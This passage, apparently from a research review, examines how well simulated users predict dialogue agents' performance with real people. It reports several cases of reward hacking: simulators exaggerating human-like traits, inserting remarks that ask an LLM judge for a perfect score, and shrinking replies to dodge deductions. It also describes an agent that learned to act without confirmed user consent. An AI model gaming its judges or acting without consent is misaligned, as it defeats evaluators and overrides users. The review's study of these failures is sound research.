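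The same doubt applies to the best-known result for UserLM-8B. Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 mathematics and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when it also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic. But UserLM-8B often added demands that were not in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users do this too, though no people attempted these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from realistic difficulty and how much from a small model failing to stick to the task.

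Later fine-tuned simulators have done better on τ-bench. In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public collections, then used reinforcement learning on specific simulation tasks. Its index was close to that of DeepSeek-V3.1, and it scored 93.2 for reaction to errors, almost the same as the 93.5 obtained by comparing groups of people with each other. Phan and colleagues found that the agent's success rate with purpose-built simulators was within 10.3 points of its rate with people, while its rate with every off-the-shelf model was at least 14.9 points away. The low scores of the first four fine-tuned simulators therefore reflect those particular models more than fine-tuning in general. Only trials with people can show whether simulators that resemble people more closely also train better assistants.

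### Which people the simulator resembles

All these comparisons treat people as one population. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with separate groups of people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed 4 of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with a GPT-4o agent. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

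The agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50.0% with GPT-4o playing the customer, 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between the two groups of speakers remained after the team adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were in that age group. Success rates in the other three countries lay between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulator's average was therefore close for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English, an error that a developer would have missed by checking it only against the first group.

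Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated users make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of Americans. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0%. This finding is weaker than it looks because the team sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. If the agent's true success rate on a task is one in five, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time, so it probably failed every run of some tasks by chance. The comparison between groups does not have this problem, since all the groups drew on the same tasks.

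The failures also had different causes. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. People more often misread their instructions or followed them only in part. Because of this coverage gap, an agent trained with such a simulator would get too little practice at recovering from customers' mistakes.

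Adjusting the prompt made the simulator match some groups better and others worse. Telling it to limit its politeness brought its results closer to those of Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but further from those of Nigerians and speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the average error for Indian participants by 7.9 percentage points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points.

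### Simulators trained to pass as human

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, train a simulator directly on whether its messages can pass for a particular person's. A language model acting as judge sees some of that person's earlier messages and two replies to the same conversation, one real and one generated. It gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the generated one does. The reward is

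(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

The score is capped at 5, so a reply gets no extra reward for seeming much more human than the real one, though a 5 is still rewarded more than a 4, which marks a tie. The team added the cap because early versions of the simulator produced replies that seemed much more human than the real ones, which the team recognised as reward hacking.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply. People chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time on chat conversations, give or take 5 points, and 50% of the time on Reddit discussions. People would choose a perfect imitation half the time, so the chat result suggests that even with the cap, the simulator may have learned to exaggerate what readers take to be signs of a human writer. The test covered only one reply at a time, so a simulator could pass it on every turn and still reveal information faster than a person would over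 a whole conversation.

Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator may learn to exploit its judge's blind spots, as happened in the training runs for *OdysSim*. In a social role-play task, the simulator began to insert remarks addressed to the judge, such as that the relationship deserved a perfect score. Such remarks appeared in 20% to 25% of its outputs until the team added a detector and a penalty, which brought the rate close to zero. In another task, the judge subtracted points for each mistake, and the simulator's replies shrank to phrases like "I'm fine", which contain almost nothing to mark down.

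## Tests on a second simulator

Developers can use a *cross-simulator test* to check for simulator exploitation without recruiting people. They train a policy with one simulator, A, and then test it with a different one, B, playing the user. If the policy has learned a behavior that earns reward only because of an error in A, that behavior should stop earning reward with B, as long as B does not share the error.

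Some simulated users are harder to serve than others, so comparing a policy's score with A to its score with B can mislead. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rates with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 differed by nearly 9 percentage points, with no training involved. A fairer comparison tests every policy with B. It compares J(π<sub>A</sub>, B), the score of the policy trained with A, to either J(π<sub>B</sub>, B), the score of one trained with B, or the score of an untrained policy. Suh and colleagues interpret their own results this way, comparing assistants only when they were tested with the same simulator.

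### The flight-booking experiment of 2005

Schatzmann and colleagues fitted three user models to the same 697 recorded calls, which 97 people had made to four hand-written booking systems. The models were the bigram model, the more constrained version by Levin and colleagues, and Pietquin's model, which gives the caller a goal and some memory. They then trained one policy on each model with table-based Q-learning.

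The tests used a finer score than the training reward. A policy earned 25 points for each of the four slots it filled and another 25 for each it confirmed, and it lost 1 point per system action, so a perfect call scored a little under 200. The policy trained on the bigram model averaged 129.9 over 100 calls with that model. The best hand-written system had averaged 108.2 with real callers. Testing on the training simulator was the usual practice at the time, and by that measure the learned policy was 20% better.

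With Pietquin's model as the caller, the same policy averaged 62.9. The policy trained on Pietquin's model did well with it, so the result was not due to the simulated caller being harder to serve. The policies trained on the better models did not suffer when tested on the bigram model, where all three policies scored about the same.

The team found the cause by reading the policy. A booking system can confirm a value explicitly ("Did you say London?") or implicitly, by mentioning it in passing ("Flying to London"). In many states the bigram policy only confirmed implicitly. Callers in the recordings had often spoken after turns that contained an implicit confirmation, and the bigram model could not learn that an implicit confirmation on its own doesn't need an answer, so its simulated caller kept replying. Pietquin's caller usually stayed silent, especially if the value was right, and the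 policy used up turn after turn without getting a reply.

This is good evidence of simulator exploitation. The policy's heavy use of implicit confirmation depends on a known error in the bigram model, and the policies trained on the other two models used implicit confirmation much less. Real callers would also plausibly behave more like Pietquin's model in this respect.

Changing the simulated caller did not expose the better-known habit of asking several questions at once, though, because all three callers shared the error that rewarded it. On average, the three policies requested more than 90% of the missing slots in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-written systems. Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that a policy learned with a good user model "generalises well to other types of user model". Their results support that conclusion only for errors on which the models differ.

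### Scoring policies on recorded calls

The same team tried to avoid simulated callers. They looked at recorded calls in which the old system happened to act as the new policy would have, and checked whether those calls had gone well. They could not replay a recorded call with the new policy, because the caller had been answering the old system's questions.

For every system action in a recorded call, the researchers looked up where the learned policy ranked that action. The action scored 1 if it was the policy's first choice, 1/2 if it was the second, 1/3 if it was the third, and so on. The call's similarity to the policy was the average of these scores. Across 643 calls, the correlation between similarity and reward was 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for the Levin policy and 0.16 for the bigram policy.

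The order matches the cross-simulator test, and the Pietquin policy also came first under two other measures of similarity. But the correlations are weak. Even at 0.28, similarity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in reward. Schatzmann and colleagues considered the bigram policy's 0.16 statistically insignificant because it was below 0.195, but that threshold is for a sample of about 100. For 643 independent calls it would be about 0.08, so the bigram policy probably had some merit too.

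A bigger limitation is that none of the recorded systems habitually asked for everything at once, so the recordings provide little evidence about the habit that most needed checking. The method can show that a policy's ordinary choices are sensible, which is roughly what the team claimed.

### "User simulator hacking" in a language-model agent

Two decades later, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a language model in *LOGIGEN*, a paper mainly about a method for generating customer-service tasks. Each task has a database that the agent has to bring into a specified final state. In a side experiment, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of these tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer, and varied only DeepSeek's sampling temperature.

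Temperature controls how random a language model's wording is. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and draws one according to those probabilities. Before the draw, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.1 the power is 10, so two tokens with chances of 60% and 40% end up with 98.3% and 1.7%. A simulated customer at this temperature gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same question.

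The agent trained with the low-temperature customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. The team then tested both agents at successive stages of training on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The low-temperature agent's score stayed high throughout with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked at around 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained at T = 1 held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

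The reward in these runs came from comparing the database with its target. No language model judged the conversations, so the agent could not raise its reward by flattering a judge. It could have exploited the simulated customer only through the customer's replies, for example by wording a question so that DeepSeek-V3.2, which played the customer, revealed more than it should.

A database check can also miss bad behavior. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen agent on τ²-bench with a similar reward, then made the customer's "yes" inaudible when the agent asked for confirmation. Before training, the agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward depended only on the final database, so an agent was not penalized for acting without consent if the simulated customer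 would have agreed anyway.

Zeng and colleagues' result is more convincing because they tracked the score over time instead of making a single comparison. GPT-4.1 was an equally difficult customer at steps 600 and 1,000, so its difficulty can't explain the decline. The higher training reward is weaker evidence, because a predictable customer is also easier to learn from without any reward hacking.

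It is less clear that exploitation caused the decline. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw out hints, but they infer this from the shape of the curves, not from an analysis of what the agent said. A coverage gap could produce the same curve, because a customer with little variety gives the agent little practice, and an agent can lose skills that it never needs. Raising the temperature doesn't separate the two explanations because it makes the customer both less predictable and more varied.

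The same paper's main result shows how easily such problems stay hidden. After training, the 32-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 79.5% of τ²-bench tasks, close to GPT-5's 80.0%. But DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated the customer in both the agent's training and its test, while GPT-4.1 simulated the customer in GPT-5's test. The training did use the safer temperature of 1.

### When the second user is simply harder

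Bao and colleagues' main experiment shows that a drop in success rate on a second simulator can be misleading. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the simulated customer throughout, and made a harder version of it by replacing about 40% of the sentences in its replies with the word "inaudible". The table gives the success rates of a four-billion-parameter agent on τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant booking tasks.

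| Agent trained with | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, masked | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Clear replies | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| Masked replies | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

When sentences were removed from the customer's replies, the agent trained on clear replies lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench and 10.9 on ToolWOZ. The untrained agent lost a similar amount, and practice with masked replies did not help. The missing information made the task harder for every agent, so the drop does not show that the trained agent had overfitted to articulate customers.

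Even retraining can give the wrong answer if the learning algorithm is too weak to benefit from the new practice. Bao and colleagues also developed a training method that credits individual turns rather than whole conversations. With this method, a two-billion-parameter agent scored 76.8% on masked ToolWOZ conversations after masked practice and 72.9% after clear practice. The larger agent scored 81.5% and 80.8%. Part of the smaller agent's loss may therefore have been a coverage gap that the standard algorithm could not close.

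A second simulator can also have its own peculiarities. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to make sales calls for a food-delivery company and tested them with six language models playing the merchant, all with the same instructions and personas. DeepSeek-V3.2 was such a strict merchant that the untrained agents almost never got it to accept, so a low score with it would reflect its strictness more than the agent's ability.

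### Policies that carried over

Some policies do no worse when the simulator changes. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents with a single Qwen model as the merchant, and the agents improved with all six simulators. The acceptance rate rose by an average of 15.5 points for the smaller agent and 13.8 for the larger.

That makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned the Qwen model's verbal habits. It is weaker evidence that they would persuade real merchants, because the six simulators shared both their personas and the rule that a merchant's willingness could rise substantially only when the agent resolved a concern on a prepared list. If real merchants refuse for reasons that aren't on the list, or don't become more willing when someone answers their objections, all six simulators are wrong in the same way, which is the same problem as with the four-slot question.

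In a small experiment, Bao and colleagues trained one agent with gpt-oss-20b as the simulated customer and another with the larger gpt-oss-120b, then tested each agent with both simulated customers.

| Trained with | Passes through the training tasks | Success with gpt-oss-20b | Success with gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 35.3 | 39.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 41.2 | 36.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 | 37.3 | 45.1 |
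| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 43.1 | 44.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 46.1 | 44.1 |

After four passes, each agent did better than the other with the customer it had trained on, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this advantage had disappeared. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with their agent becoming more specialised as training went on, but the contrast is weak evidence. Each figure comes from 102 conversations, so chance could easily move it by 5 points, and the team trained each agent only once. Training also stopped after 40 steps, long before the point at which Zeng and colleagues' agent began to decline.

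In the broadest recent comparison, Phan and colleagues trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own simulator, which they had fitted to human conversations. They tested both agents in eight environments with nine simulators that neither had trained with. The agent trained with the fitted simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 against 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

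The agent trained with GPT-5.5 trailed by 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, more than its average deficit of 3.4. If it had mainly learned to exploit GPT-5.5, it should have trailed least with that model's close relatives, such as GPT-5.6. The purpose-built simulator may instead have provided better practice. Phan and colleagues did not report the agent's score with GPT-5.5 itself, so their results don't show whether it had gained points there that it lost with other simulators.

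Neither Schatzmann and colleagues nor Zeng and colleagues tried their policies on people. Without people, a cross-simulator test can show that a policy performs differently with two simulators, but not which result better predicts its performance with people. If B is the worse model of people, a policy that fails with B may still serve callers well. Suh and colleagues nevertheless propose the test as a practical stand-in for a trial with people. Checking that proposal requires testing the same policies both on a second simulator and on people, as Kreyssig and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2019) and Suh and colleagues all did.

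## Trials with people: task dialogue systems

In 2018 Kreyssig and colleagues tested the same policies across simulators and with people. Their two simulated users for a restaurant phone line were the hand-written agenda-based simulator and their own neural simulator, which they had fitted to recorded calls. They trained five policies on each simulator, from different random starting points, and tested every policy in 1,000 dialogues with each simulator. The table shows the average success rates, in percent, after a short and a long training run.

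| Training | Success with agenda simulator | Success with neural simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda simulator, 1,000 dialogues | 98.4 | 42.3 |
| Agenda simulator, 4,000 dialogues | 99.5 | 45.5 |
| Neural simulator, 1,000 dialogues | 97.3 | 95.4 |
| Neural simulator, 4,000 dialogues | 94.0 | 96.6 |

Policies trained on the neural simulator succeeded more than 95% of the time, so it was not simply harder to satisfy. From these figures alone, a developer would expect the agenda-trained policies to fail with about half of real callers.

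### What happened with a thousand real dialogues

The team then chose four policies to test with people. For each training simulator, it picked one policy that had done best with the neural simulator and one that had done best with the agenda simulator. The team recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned them at random to one of the four policies. The callers spoke to the system through a commercial speech recogniser, and each policy handled 250 dialogues.

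| Trained with | Picked for its score with | Success with people | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, 4,000 dialogues | Neural | 91.8% | ±3.4 |
| Neural, 1,000 dialogues | Agenda | 93.4% | ±3.1 |
| Agenda, 4,000 dialogues | Neural | 90.0% | ±3.7 |
| Agenda, 4,000 dialogues | Agenda | 88.5% | ±4.0 |

The margins come from the usual formula for a proportion, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the third policy, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/250), or 3.7 points.

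The agenda-trained policies did far better with people than with the neural simulator. The policy that scored 90.0% with people had scored 71.5% with the neural simulator, the best in its group of five. The group averaged 45.5% with that simulator, so the other four policies averaged 39.0%. One of those four scored 88.5% with people. Another comparison showed a similar gap, in which a policy lost about 11 points with people, while its group had lost about 60 on a second simulator.

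Kreyssig and colleagues concluded that their neural simulator trained better policies. The evidence favors this conclusion but isn't firm. Pooling the two policies from each simulator gives the neural-trained ones a lead of 3.4 points, with a margin of error of 3.6. That margin would be wider if some people took part in several dialogues.

Two features of the trial probably raised the scores of all four policies. Every caller had a goal that the system could meet, whereas a simulated user sometimes asked for a restaurant that did not exist and had to change its request. The trial therefore could not show whether the agenda-trained policies handled such changes badly. The callers also judged whether the dialogue had succeeded, while in simulation a program checked every constraint and request. Zhou and colleagues found that people often approve of interactions that a program marks as failures.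 The fall from 99.9% to 88.5% is not strictly a transfer gap, because the two figures measure different things. The comparison among the four policies is sounder, since people judged them all in the same way.

### A sign of over-optimisation

In the first table, as training increased from 1,000 to 4,000 dialogues, the neural-trained policies' success rate rose from 95.4% to 96.6% with the neural simulator but fell from 97.3% to 94.0% with the agenda simulator. That decline more than doubled their failure rate and appeared in all five training runs. Agenda-trained policies improved with both simulators over the same period. Kreyssig and colleagues suggest that the neural-trained policies may have learned to exploit shortcomings of the neural simulator.

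That is what over-optimisation of a learned human model would look like, with the agenda simulator standing in for people. But the agenda simulator is an imperfect stand-in, and the neural-trained policies might have been unlearning habits that only it rewarded, in which case they lost nothing of value. The trial with people is slight evidence against this, because the policy with the shorter training did better, at 93.4% against 91.8%. However, the margin of error on that 1.6-point difference is 4.6 points, and the team had picked the two policies by different criteria. The trial is also too weak to support Kreyssig and colleagues' claim that it shows overfitting too. They base the claim on the fact that, for each training simulator, the policy that did better with people was the one that had done best on the *other* simulator. The second of those differences is only 1.5 points.

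### Six simulators and six hundred people

In *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019) built six simulated users for the same kind of task. Three choose the user's next act from an agenda, using rules and probabilities that the team set by hand. The other three learned how to continue a conversation by training on MultiWOZ, a public collection of written dialogues in which a person played the booking system. To word the user's turns, one simulator in each group fills in templates written by people, and another retrieves sentences that real users had written. The third agenda simulator generates sentences with a neural network, and the third learned one is "end to end", meaning that a single network handles understanding, choice and wording.

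The team trained a separate booking system with each of six simulators, then tested every system with all six. Each figure below is the percentage of 200 dialogues that succeeded.

| System trained with | Agenda, template | Agenda, retrieval | Agenda, generation | Learned, template | Learned, retrieval | Learned, end to end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, template | 97.5 | 54.0 | 72.5 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 77.0 | 82.0 |
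| Agenda, retrieval | 96.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 82.0 | 93.5 |
| Agenda, generation | 79.0 | 78.5 | 95.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 81.5 | 88.2 |
| Learned, template | 30.5 | 23.0 | 35.5 | 99.0 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 61.6 |
| Learned, retrieval | 30.0 | 23.0 | 30.0 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 57.3 |
| Learned, end to end | 20.0 | 23.5 | 20.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 | 77.0 | 46.1 |

Systems trained with an agenda simulator also worked with the learned simulators, but no system trained with a learned simulator succeeded more than 35.5% of the time with the agenda simulator.

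The team then had 100 people on Mechanical Turk try each system and say whether it had solved their problem. They scored "yes" as 1, "partially" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The next table compares the average, as a percentage, with two scores that a developer could have obtained without human testers. The success rate with the training simulator comes from a separate test of 100 dialogues, so it differs slightly from the one in the first table. Ranks are in brackets.

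| System trained with | Success with training simulator | Average over six simulators | Solved, according to people | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, template | 98.3 (1) | 82.0 (3) | 81.4 (4) | 4.29 |
| Agenda, retrieval | 92.5 (5) | 93.5 (1) | 90.6 (1) | 4.52 |
| Agenda, generation | 98.0 (2) | 88.2 (2) | 90.4 (2) | 4.38 |
| Learned, template | 97.8 (3) | 61.6 (4) | 78.1 (5) | 3.87 |
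| Learned, retrieval | 96.5 (4) | 57.3 (5) | 82.3 (3) | 4.23 |
| Learned, end to end | 79.8 (6) | 46.1 (6) | 60.7 (6) | 3.42 |

Shi and colleagues did not calculate how well either score predicts people's answers, but the ranks make it easy. Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For success with the training simulator, the squared differences are 9, 16, 0, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/210 = 0.14. For the average over six simulators they are 1, 0, 0, 1, 4 and 0, which add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/210 = 0.83. The order stays the same if each system's own training simulator is left out of its average.

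Six systems are very few for comparing rankings. Of the 720 possible orders, 21 would match the human ranking at least as well as the six-simulator average does, so chance alone would produce such a match about 3% of the time. The human ranking is also uncertain, because each "solved" figure has a margin of 5 to 7 points. If the top two systems, at 90.6% and 90.4%, swapped places, the two correlations would become 0.31 and 0.77.

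Success with the training simulator did correctly identify the end-to-end system as the worst. That one system raises the ordinary correlation, which uses the percentages instead of the ranks, to 0.77. Among the other five systems, it is −0.54. A developer could have used the training score to reject a clear failure, but not to choose among systems that all seemed to work.

The average over the six simulators predicts how the systems rank much better than it predicts their success rates with people. The system trained with the learned retrieval simulator averaged 57.3% over all six simulators and 27.7% over the three agenda simulators, but it solved 82.3% of people's problems.

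### Practice that the learned simulators did not give

Shi and colleagues had also asked ten volunteers to read conversations between each simulator and a rule-based booking system. The volunteers rated the learned template simulator highest, at 4.74 out of 5, but the system trained with it ranked fifth of six when tested with people. The agenda retrieval simulator scored only 3.74 and produced the best system. Across all six simulators, the rank correlation between the volunteers' overall rating and the "solved" figure is −0.09, so the simulators that readers rated higher did not tend to produce better systems.

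Shi and colleagues attributed the learned simulators' poor results to conversational paths that those simulators seldom took. For example, a user who hears a recommendation may ask whether there is anything else. The agenda simulators had an explicit rule for asking this, and the learned ones did not. In the team's count of simulated users' acts, the agenda simulators asked the question more often. Systems trained with learned simulators therefore had less practice answering it and were less prepared when real people asked.

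By the definitions used so far, this is a coverage gap, not exploitation. A learned simulator is especially prone to it because it is fitted to reproduce the main dialogue paths in its data, so a rare question can almost disappear. The explanation is plausible, but the team did not count how many failed human dialogues involved this question, or add the question to the learned simulators and retrain.

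A hand-written simulator had a second coverage gap, in its wording. The success rate of the system trained with agenda templates fell from 97.5% to 54.0% when the simulated user kept the same agenda but used retrieved sentences. In a sample of 200 dialogues, the template simulator used 180 different words and the retrieval simulator used 383. The booking system's record of the conversation included a count of the words in the user's last sentence, so unfamiliar words could directly affect its choice of action. The system trained with retrieved sentences did no worse with the template simulator, where it succeeded 96.0% of the time.

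### Why the two studies disagree

Kreyssig and colleagues found that a learned simulator trained slightly better policies than a hand-written one. Shi and colleagues found the opposite, with a larger difference. In their study, the three systems trained with hand-written, agenda-based simulators solved 87.5% of people's problems on average. Systems trained with the two better learned simulators averaged 80.2%, and the average falls to 73.7% when the system trained with the end-to-end simulator is included.

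Part of the answer is that the labels "learned" and "hand-written" describe these simulators badly. In the neural simulator of Kreyssig and colleagues, a hand-written program handled the user's goal, and another program supplied the network with the details the system had misunderstood and the requests that were still open. The network picked its sentences at random from the more likely candidates so that its answers to the same question would vary. It was trained on conversations between people and a real automated system, which misheard them and sometimes had nothing to offer. Shi and colleagues trained their learned simulators on conversations in which a human played the system, and they describe this data as relatively clean. It probably contains fewer of the misunderstandings that an automated system causes.

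The agenda simulators also differed. The one in the 2018 study produced dialogue acts, so policies trained on it didn't have to handle free text. Shi and colleagues gave theirs three kinds of wording and wrote rules for many corner cases.

The cross-simulator tests fit this explanation. In 2018, policies trained with the neural simulator worked with both kinds of simulator, while agenda-trained policies worked only with their own. In 2019, only the agenda-trained systems worked with both. In each study, the policies that worked with both kinds also did better with people. The amount of human behaviour that a simulator makes the policy practise seems to be what matters, and simulators built by either method can provide that practice.

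Some of the difference between Shi and colleagues' six systems could also be due to chance in training, because they tried only one system per simulator on people. In the 2018 study, five policies were trained on the agenda simulator with the same algorithm, yet one scored 71.5% when tested with the neural simulator while the others averaged 39.0%.

In *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, Lemon and Liu (2007) examined whether harder practice always helps, using only simulated users. They trained policies for a three-slot system with two kinds of user and two levels of speech recognition error. The cooperative user followed probabilities estimated from recorded flight-booking calls. The uncooperative user chose its acts at random, so it was as likely to stay silent as to answer. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 test dialogues.

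| Tested with | Trained: cooperative, low noise | Trained: cooperative, high noise | Trained: uncooperative, low noise | Trained: uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.7 | 74.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 49.6 | 50.1 | 21.1 | 25.4 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 23.7 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 39.4 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 10.0 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 10.2 |

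When the user stayed the same, training with high noise was at least as good as training with low noise, even for a system that would later run in low noise. The gains were only 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the smallest was not statistically significant. The choice of simulated user mattered far more. When tested with a cooperative user in high noise, a policy trained with the random user in low noise scored 21.1, while one trained with that same cooperative user and noise level scored 50.1.

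Lemon and Liu also write that policies trained on uncooperative users do well with cooperative ones but not vice versa, but their table doesn't support this. In low noise, the policy trained with the random user scores 18.8 points below the matching policy when tested with the cooperative user. The policy trained with the cooperative user scores 13.9 points below the matching policy when tested with the random user. In high noise, the cooperative-trained policies do about as well with the random user as the matching policy, or better. Training with a difficult user seems to help only if the difficulties resemble those the policy will face later, and a user who answers at random gives it little to learn from.

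### Policies that did well with people

The clearest success came from a very small simulator. *Adaptive Referring Expression Generation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Janarthanam and Lemon, 2010) describes a system that talks people through setting up a home broadband connection. It can refer to each part by a technical term ("broadband filter") or a description ("small white box"). Experts do better with the term and novices with the description, but the system doesn't know in advance which kind of user it has.

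The team fitted the simulated user to just 12 recorded dialogues. The simulated user starts with the knowledge of a novice, an expert or someone in between. Its probability of asking for clarification depends on whether people often asked about the part, whether the system used a term or a description, and whether the simulated user knows the term. The reward was the share of expressions that suited the user's initial knowledge. Over about 5,000 simulated dialogues, the policy learned to begin with some technical terms to test the user's knowledge, then generalise from the reaction. If a user asked what an "ethernet cable" was, the system then used descriptions for the ethernet light and the ethernet socket too.

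Thirty-six students then used either this policy or a hand-written one. The hand-written policy used technical terms by default and adapted only for terms that the user had already shown they knew or didn't know. *Adaptive Generation in Dialogue Systems* (Janarthanam and Lemon, 2014) compared the results with those from simulation.

| Measure | Hand-written, simulated users | Learned, simulated users | Hand-written, people | Learned, people |
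|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable expressions | 74.5% | 80.0% | 63.9% | 84.7% |
| Length of dialogue | 9.2 min | 8.1 min | 7.9 min | 7.0 min |
| Correct connections | – | – | 84.7% | 99.5% |

The learned policy scored 4.7 points higher with people than with its simulator (a transfer gap of −4.7). Its lead over the hand-written policy was 5.5 points with the simulator and 20.8 with people, so the simulated results understated the benefit of training.

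A policy had little opportunity to exploit this simulator. It only chose between two expressions, and a fixed program handled the rest of the dialogue. The reward compared each choice with what the user had known at the start, so the policy couldn't gain by prompting a convenient reply. The simulator mainly had to get one simple pattern right, that people tend to ask when they hear a term they don't know. A hidden human also interpreted the students' speech, which removed a common source of trouble.

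The students hardly noticed the improvement. The 2010 paper reports a significantly better rating on only one of eight questions, about how easy it was to identify objects. The 2014 analysis finds no significant difference on any question. A stronger hand-written policy than the one in this trial, with five profiles of user knowledge, was tested only in simulation. It scored 77.5% there, not significantly below the learned policy.

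In an earlier trial with a similar outcome, Lemon, Georgila and Henderson tested a tourist-information system on 18 people in 180 dialogues (*Evaluating Effectiveness and Portability of Reinforcement Learned Dialogue Strategies with Real Users*, 2006). People considered 81.8% of tasks complete with the learned policy and 67.6% with a hand-written one, and the learned policy took 11.6 system turns instead of 14.9. However, the policy had learned from recorded flight bookings, not from a simulated user. The researchers had used simulated users only to evaluate it, and in that evaluation it beat the best of the recorded systems by 37%. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for testing policies on simulated users than for training on them. Part of the learned policy's advantage also came from skipping questions. The database held only six hotels, six bars and six restaurants, so the system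 could leave a slot empty and still read out a short list, which would work less well in a real city.

### A learned simulator with live users

In *The Bottleneck Simulator*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018) tried a learned human model on a harder problem, open-ended chat. Their system competed in the 2017 Alexa Prize, an Amazon contest for spoken chatbots. It had 22 components that each proposed a reply, and the policy chose one. At the end, users rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

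Both the responder and the evaluator were learned models. The responder, fitted to about 500,000 recorded exchanges, predicted only three features of the user's next turn: the kind of act (one of ten), the mood (one of three), and whether the remark was generic. This gave 60 possible combinations. The simulator then picked a real recorded conversation with the predicted combination and continued from there. The evaluator was a neural network fitted to about 200,000 ratings of individual replies by paid annotators.

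The team ran three live tests with about 3,000 users in total. The main baseline was a policy trained without a simulator. It learned from recorded conversations and their final user ratings, using a standard learning algorithm called REINFORCE.

| Average user rating | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the simulator | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |
| Trained on recordings | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
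| Hand-written rules | 2.86 ± 0.22 | – | – |

Serban and colleagues emphasise the first test, in which the simulator-trained policy beat five others. It came second in the next test and was about level in the third. Across the three tests, the average difference between the two learned policies, with more weight on the more precise tests, is −0.01, give or take 0.13. Training with the simulator was therefore not measurably better or worse than learning from the recordings. The simulator-trained policy did beat the hand-written rules in the one test that included them.

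Exploitation may have been mild because the policy started as a copy of one trained to predict the annotators' ratings, and the team froze its first few layers, which limited how far it could change. It scored no higher in the simulator than the policy it started from, which the team took as a sign that it had not overfitted. Still, the simulator's scores were a poor guide to how users would rate other policies. The starting policy scored level with the simulator-trained one and well above the hand-written rules, but live users gave the starting policy 2.80 and the rules 2.86.

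### How large the gap is

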